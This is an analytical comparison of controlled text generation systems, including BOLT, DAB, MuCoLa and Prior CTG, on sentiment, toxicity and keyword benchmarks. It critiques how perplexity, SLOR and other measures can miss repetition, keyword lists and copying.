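In the sentiment test, each system continued short prompts with 12, 20 or 50 tokens of positive text. The internal classifier and one of the two external classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews, and the other external classifier on SST-2 film reviews. The classifier and CoLA columns give average probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of texts in earlier tables.

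| System | Internal classifier | External, Yelp | External, SST-2 | CoLA | Repeated word triples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 9.1% | 34.8 |
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 | 0.731 | 6.1% | 15.9 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.08% | 9.9 |
| LM-Steer | – | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.564 | 11.7% | 72.2 |
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 0.860 | 0.4% | 11.8 |

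DAB has the best balance of positivity, fluency and grammaticality. BOLT is slightly more fluent but less positive, and LM-Steer is about as positive but much less grammatical. LM-Steer scores higher than DAB on the Yelp classifier, though by less than the margin of error, whereas Pynadath and Zhang write that DAB scores highest on all three classifiers. Every system scores higher on the SST-2 classifier than on the external Yelp one, whichever data the system learned from, so the SST-2 classifier is probably more likely to label any text positive.

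COLD's text is fairly fluent but hardly positive. One continuation of "The horse" begins "The horse head was still in the water". Kumar and colleagues found that a Yelp-trained classifier labelled 48 per cent of plain GPT-2's 20-token continuations positive, so COLD's 0.515 suggests that the constraint had little effect. COLD's original experiments had no sentiment task. Pynadath and Zhang adapted its published code for their tests, and a different weight for the sentiment term might have changed the result. COLD's top-k filter may also have weakened the constraint.

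The systems differed less on the toxicity test. On 1,000 prompts, Perspective API classified 6.8 per cent of DAB's and BOLT's texts as toxic, 7.6 per cent of MuCoLa's, 7.9 per cent of LM-Steer's and 10.2 per cent of COLD's. DAB did better on the worst cases, as its highest toxicity score per prompt averaged 0.211, while the others averaged between 0.264 and 0.269. Perplexity varied more, from 25.6 for DAB to 58.0 for MuCoLa, with BOLT at 27.3.

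### Keywords under the same protocol

The keyword test had seven topics with four words each. The words for the military topic were "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield". A system might have to work them into a text that starts with "Once upon a time", and the text counted as a success if it contained at least one of the four.

Pynadath and Zhang recognised that this measure counts a word even when it adds nothing to the sentence, so they had GPT-4o write 120 reference sentences per topic and used BERTScore to measure how closely each output matched them.

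| System | At least one keyword | BERTScore | CoLA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 100% | 0.808 | 0.248 | 475 |
| COLD | 100% | 0.812 | 0.205 | 242 |
| BOLT | 99.1% | 0.829 | 0.705 | 32.0 |
| BOLT with a keyword instruction | 99.7% | 0.812 | 0.705 | 38.2 |
| DAB with a keyword instruction | 99.0% | 0.830 | 0.726 | 23.4 |

MuCoLa and COLD had 100% success rates, but their text was mostly ungrammatical. MuCoLa's military sample includes "the great battlefield the powerful headquarters a torpedo of the good and infantry". Both systems would rank above DAB on success rate alone.

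The fluency comparison is not quite fair to MuCoLa, though. Its sample contains all four keywords, while the BOLT and DAB samples for the same prompt contain only "infantry". Fitting four military terms into a fairy-tale opening is much harder than fitting in one, but both count equally toward the success rate. Pynadath and Zhang do not report the average number of keywords each system included, so part of the difference in perplexity may come from MuCoLa including more of them.

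BERTScore is less informative than intended. All the scores lie within 0.022 of one another, and giving BOLT the instruction lowered its BERTScore by 0.017 without changing its CoLA score. BOLT with the instruction has the same BERTScore as COLD, although BOLT's text is far more grammatical.

### Why MuCoLa's perplexity rose from 23.5 to 475

In its original keyword experiment, MuCoLa had a perplexity of 23.5, lower than any competing system. Pynadath and Zhang's figure for MuCoLa is twenty times as high, and several differences between the experiments contribute to the gap.

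One difference between the tests is the choice of words. The original test used word sets from CommonGen that describe everyday scenes, such as "dog", "leash", "sidewalk" and "walk", and MuCoLa wrote without a prompt. The later test combined specialist terms with an unrelated opening. The experiments in *BOLT* suggest that word choice has a large effect, since MuCoLa's perplexity there was 26 on CommonGen and 125 on topic words.

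The original procedure also favoured low perplexity, because Kumar and colleagues kept the output with the lowest perplexity for each keyword set and let GPT-2 XL extend short outputs to 40 tokens without constraints.

The extension alone can greatly lower perplexity. An opening of 10 tokens with a perplexity of 475, followed by 30 tokens with a perplexity of 15, has an overall perplexity of about 36. Repetition in the continuation lowers it further. One output contains a sentence about a dog and a frisbee, followed by "Laura S." four times in a row.

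A second keyword test in the same paper allowed texts of up to 90 tokens. MuCoLa wrote at most 40 of these, so in a full-length text more than half of the tokens came from ordinary sampling from the language model. MuCoLa's reported perplexity on this test was 29.4, and all five keywords always appeared.

These differences probably do not explain the whole increase. In the toxicity tests, which involve no such continuation, MuCoLa's perplexity also rose, from 29.9 in its own paper to 58.0 in the later comparison. These two figures are not strictly comparable either, because the prompts differed and Pynadath and Zhang scored the prompt together with the continuation.

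COLD's perplexity on the keyword task also rose, from 55 to 242. Its original results came from the best of 16 samples, but anyone who ran the public code unchanged would have scored samples without ranking them first.

### Twelve systems on four sets of prompts

To choose systems to test, Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, in September 2023 and found 380 papers. Of these, 110 proposed a new model or method of control, 44 of those dealt with sentiment, topic or keywords, and 10 came with usable code and models. They dropped two whose topic labels did not match the others', then added two systems that most of the selected papers had used as baselines and two instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct.

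This procedure guards against picking weak competitors, but it includes only one of the energy-based samplers described in earlier sections, BOLT. DAB was published after the search, and COLD, MuCoLa and Mix-and-Match are not among the twelve.

The systems continued 35 prompts from earlier work on controlled generation, 5,000 neutral web prompts, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions, each with three random seeds. For sentiment, they generated one positive and one negative text per prompt, so a system with no control would score about 50 per cent. The web prompts have 69 per cent of the weight in the averages.

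Three classifiers were used to score sentiment, two trained on SST-2 and one on Yelp. Averaging their results was a sensible precaution, because the Yelp-trained classifier recognised only 73 per cent of positive reviews in a test on Yelp data, and GeDi's success rate was 97.6 per cent with one classifier and 81.0 per cent with another.

| System | Right sentiment | SLOR | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
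|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 12.0 | 74.6 | 0.35 |
| DisCup | 91.5% | 11.4 | 117.5 | 0.50 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 11.5 | 98.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2, no examples | 90.7% | 12.9 | 46.8 | 1.9 |
| Falcon, no examples | 79.8% | 12.7 | 1,911 | 1.4 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 12.9 | 29.9 | 37.4 |
| BOLT | 63.6% | 13.2 | 17.0 | 22.8 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 10.7 | 128.8 | 14.7 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | 11.9 | 64.9 | 0.19 |

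Prior CTG and DisCup learn vectors that steer GPT-2 when placed before the text. CAT-PAW varies the strength of a steering signal from one position to the next. SLOR is a second measure of fluency, and higher scores are better.

BOLT produced the most fluent text on both measures but scored only 14 points above chance on sentiment. *BOLT* reports a speed advantage only over other energy-based systems. In the broader comparison, BOLT was slower than every system except PPLM, and Prior CTG generated about 65 texts in the time BOLT took to generate one.

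### SLOR beside perplexity

SLOR stands for syntactic log-odds ratio. It compares a text's probability under a language model with the probability that its tokens would have without any context:

SLOR = (log p(text) − log p_u(text)) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and p_u is the product of the tokens' separate probabilities. Perplexity penalises a good sentence for containing a rare word. SLOR removes the part of that penalty due to the word's rarity and keeps the part that depends on how well the word fits.

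Four invented texts, each five tokens long, show what this changes:

| Text | log p | log p_u | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the ball | −15 | −30 | 20 | 3.0 |
| The infantry crossed the river | −21 | −41 | 67 | 4.0 |
| torpedo infantry headquarters battlefield plea | −50 | −57 | 22,026 | 1.4 |
| infantry infantry infantry infantry infantry | −13 | −55 | 13 | 8.4 |

Perplexity ranks the sentence about infantry well below the one about the dog, although both are good English. SLOR avoids this and still gives the word list a low score. But it gives by far its highest score to the repeated word, which is rare on its own but almost certain after two or three copies. SLOR can therefore favor repetition even more than perplexity does.

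In Lorandi and Belz's topic results, CTRL, a language model trained to follow control codes, had the highest SLOR of any system, at 15.0. Only 8.5 per cent of its word triples were distinct, compared with at least 59 per cent for every other system. Lorandi and Belz conclude that CTRL's text is fluent despite its low diversity, but its SLOR may be high partly because it repeats itself. Some of the repetition could, however, be between texts rather than within them.

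Perplexity and SLOR agree closely on the specialised systems' sentiment texts, with a correlation of −0.98, but hardly at all once the prompted models are included. The most striking example is Falcon, which has a perplexity of 1,911 but an above-average SLOR. Lorandi and Belz suggest that perplexity underrates good but unusual text.

The averaging method may also be responsible. If 99 texts each have a perplexity of 20 and one broken text has a perplexity of 200,000, the mean is about 2,020. Averaging the logarithms first, as SLOR in effect does, gives the equivalent of a perplexity of about 22. A few malformed outputs could produce Falcon's figure even if most of its text were ordinary.

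### One keyword or all four

For the keyword comparison, Lorandi and Belz used the same seven word sets as Pynadath and Zhang, but they counted texts with at least one of a set's four words as well as texts with all four. C BART is a fine-tuned model that builds a sentence by inserting and replacing words around the keywords.

| System | At least one word | All four words | SLOR | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
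|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% | 9.7 | 694 | 0.05 |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% | 9.1 | 1,298 | 289 |
| Llama 2, no examples | 89.8% | 27.6% | 13.2 | 455 | 2.0 |
| Falcon, no examples | 63.6% | 28.8% | 11.6 | 7,487 | 1.5 |

BOLT's near-perfect success rate drops to about a quarter when all four requested words have to appear. On average, it included 65 per cent of them, or between two and three words. DAB's 99.0 per cent success rate in the other study was also measured without requiring all four words, and how often it included them all is unknown.

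C BART always includes every word, as its method would suggest, but its SLOR is the second lowest. Neither of the two systems that reliably include a keyword scores well on SLOR. BOLT's figures cover only the 35 short prompts because a full run would have taken more than ten days, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

### Original and re-tested figures

Lorandi and Belz could compare their results for six systems with those in the original papers. The table shows the share of texts with the requested property.

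| System and task | Original | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz attribute the gaps to the original evaluations, each of which used a single classifier and its own test conditions. They conclude that standard conditions remove biases in a system's favour.

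That explanation does not fit the largest gap. DExperts adds the difference between two auxiliary models to GPT-2's scores, multiplied by a strength called alpha. Lorandi and Belz list an alpha of 0.0 for DExperts, which would switch the steering off. If this is not a misprint, they tested plain GPT-2, which would be expected to score about 50 per cent. Leaving DExperts out raises the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.74, so the original figures may be a better guide than the study suggests.

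A similar problem may affect Multi CTG, a system for controlling sentiment and topic together. Its text had the right sentiment 50.1 per cent of the time, the right topic 24.9 per cent and both 12.5 per cent. With two sentiments and four topics, text unrelated to the request would score almost the same.

BOLT's drop of 15 points is harder to explain. The choice of classifier is probably not the cause, because BOLT averages between 62.6 and 65.0 per cent on all three. Text length is also an unlikely cause, since BOLT originally reached 79.7 per cent on 50-token texts. One possible cause is the number of rounds, which limits how strong the bias can grow and is not among the listed settings.

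Pynadath and Zhang obtained better results from BOLT, with average probabilities of 0.747 and 0.878 on the external classifiers. But they asked only for positive text, so their test could not show whether BOLT is weak at producing negative text.

BOLT's perplexity on the keyword task differs even more between studies. It was 8.9 in BOLT's own paper, 32.0 in Pynadath and Zhang's comparison and 1,298 in Lorandi and Belz's, although all three studies used the same kind of topic words and found at least one of them in 99 to 100 per cent of texts. A few extreme texts could have inflated the last figure, but BOLT also had the lowest SLOR of any system in that test. Perplexities from different studies are therefore weak evidence about which system writes better, even when the task has the same name.

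### Prompted and fine-tuned models

An energy-based sampler has to compete with asking a capable model for the text. On sentiment, Llama 2 was within two points of the best specialised system, had a higher SLOR, and was far ahead of BOLT. Lorandi and Belz's conclusion that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models is therefore too strong for sentiment. However, Llama 2 needed about 138 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.7 for BOLT and 6.6 for Prior CTG.

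The specialised systems' lead was clearer on topics, where Prior CTG scored 84.3 per cent and Llama 2 scored 55.6. Asking for a sentiment and a topic together narrowed it:

| System | Sentiment alone | Sentiment, with a topic | Topic alone | Topic, with a sentiment | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 64.9% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2, no examples | 89.1% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% | 48.4% |

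These scores use a majority vote of the three classifiers, so they differ slightly from the averages. When Prior CTG had to control both sentiment and topic, the two requirements competed as it combined their learned vectors, and it lost 7 points on sentiment and 18 on topic. Llama 2, which was prompted for both, lost almost nothing.

The keyword test probably underrates prompting, because its instruction was to write a text "with" the keywords and did not specify that every word had to appear. In their instruction for DAB, Pynadath and Zhang explicitly told the model to include the keywords.

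Adding two examples to the prompt lowered Llama 2's score on every task, and its keyword results collapsed on the story openings and captions. The printed template for those prompts puts the intended opening in the first example and ends with a request for a different story. If the researchers used the template as printed, the model was answering the wrong request. However, Falcon's results did not collapse with a template printed in the same order, so the error may be only in the appendix.

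Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023, and much more capable instruction-tuned models have appeared since, so the scores of these two are better read as a minimum for what prompting can achieve. A fair test of an energy-based sampler today would start from a current instruction-tuned model, prompt it for text with the required property, and measure what the sampler adds.

### Five ways to fail

The damaged or unsuitable outputs in these experiments take a few recurring forms, and no single measure detects all of them.

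| Failure | Example | Measures that reveal it | Measures that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords listed without syntax | MuCoLa: 100% success, CoLA 0.248 | CoLA, perplexity, SLOR | Keyword counts, repeated triples |
| Repetition | MuCoLa: 9.1% of triples repeated in positive text | Distinct or repeated n-grams | Perplexity, SLOR, often CoLA |
| Copying the source | Mix-and-Match without a classifier: 0.002 tokens changed | Number of changes, external classifier | BLEU, perplexity |
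| Fluent text that ignores the constraint | COLD: 0.515 positive, CoLA 0.731 | External classifier | All fluency measures |
| A keyword used without meaning | BOLT: "he would be able to infantry his" | Human readers | Keyword counts, often perplexity |

Lists of keywords are the easiest of these to detect if the evaluator scores only the text that the sampler generated. But such lists can score highly on diversity measures. In BOLT's keyword texts, 93.9 per cent of triples were distinct, far more than for any other system in that test, although using fewer prompts helped raise this figure.

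The grammar classifier misses repetition because each clause can be correct. One of MuCoLa's 50-token texts runs "the people were great, the people were the most beautiful" and continues in the same way. Kumar and colleagues report that 77.7 per cent of the texts from this version were acceptable on CoLA, almost the same as plain GPT-2's 78.3 per cent, and that the texts had about half of GPT-2's perplexity. The repetition does show in the diversity measures, where the share of distinct single words was 0.48 against GPT-2's 0.59, distinct pairs 0.77 against 0.92, and distinct triples 0.85 against 0.94.

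Counting three-word sequences also misses some repetition. LM-Steer's "wonderfully lyrical, beautifully tender, powerfully moving, beautifully lyrical" repeats two words and one idea but no three-word sequence. Counting distinct single words would detect more of this repetition.

Copying matters most in revision tasks, where it can raise BLEU scores, as it did when Mix-and-Match left nearly every Yelp review unchanged. A system can also copy its instructions. One BOLT sample printed by Pynadath and Zhang includes "a chapter mass mineral scientist relevant to science". The last three words come from the instruction they added for the keyword test, so the sample is probably from the version of BOLT that was given that instruction. Under a keyword count, this text would get credit for three of the four words.

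An external classifier normally detects fluent text that ignores the constraint, but a classifier with only two labels must label neutral text as positive or negative. For example, BOLT's continuation of "The chicken" describes a chicken that "was a gift from a friend who had", which is neutral. In *BOLT*, annotators who could also choose "neutral" found the requested sentiment much less often than the external classifier did.

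A single misused keyword is harder to detect automatically. If a 20-token text has a perplexity of 10 and one token is replaced by a word with a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity rises only to about 16, still below DAB's average on the keyword test. Matching whole words would exclude MuCoLa's sample "The book also has massive properties", where the keyword "mass" appears only as part of a longer word, but it would still accept "infantry" used as a verb.
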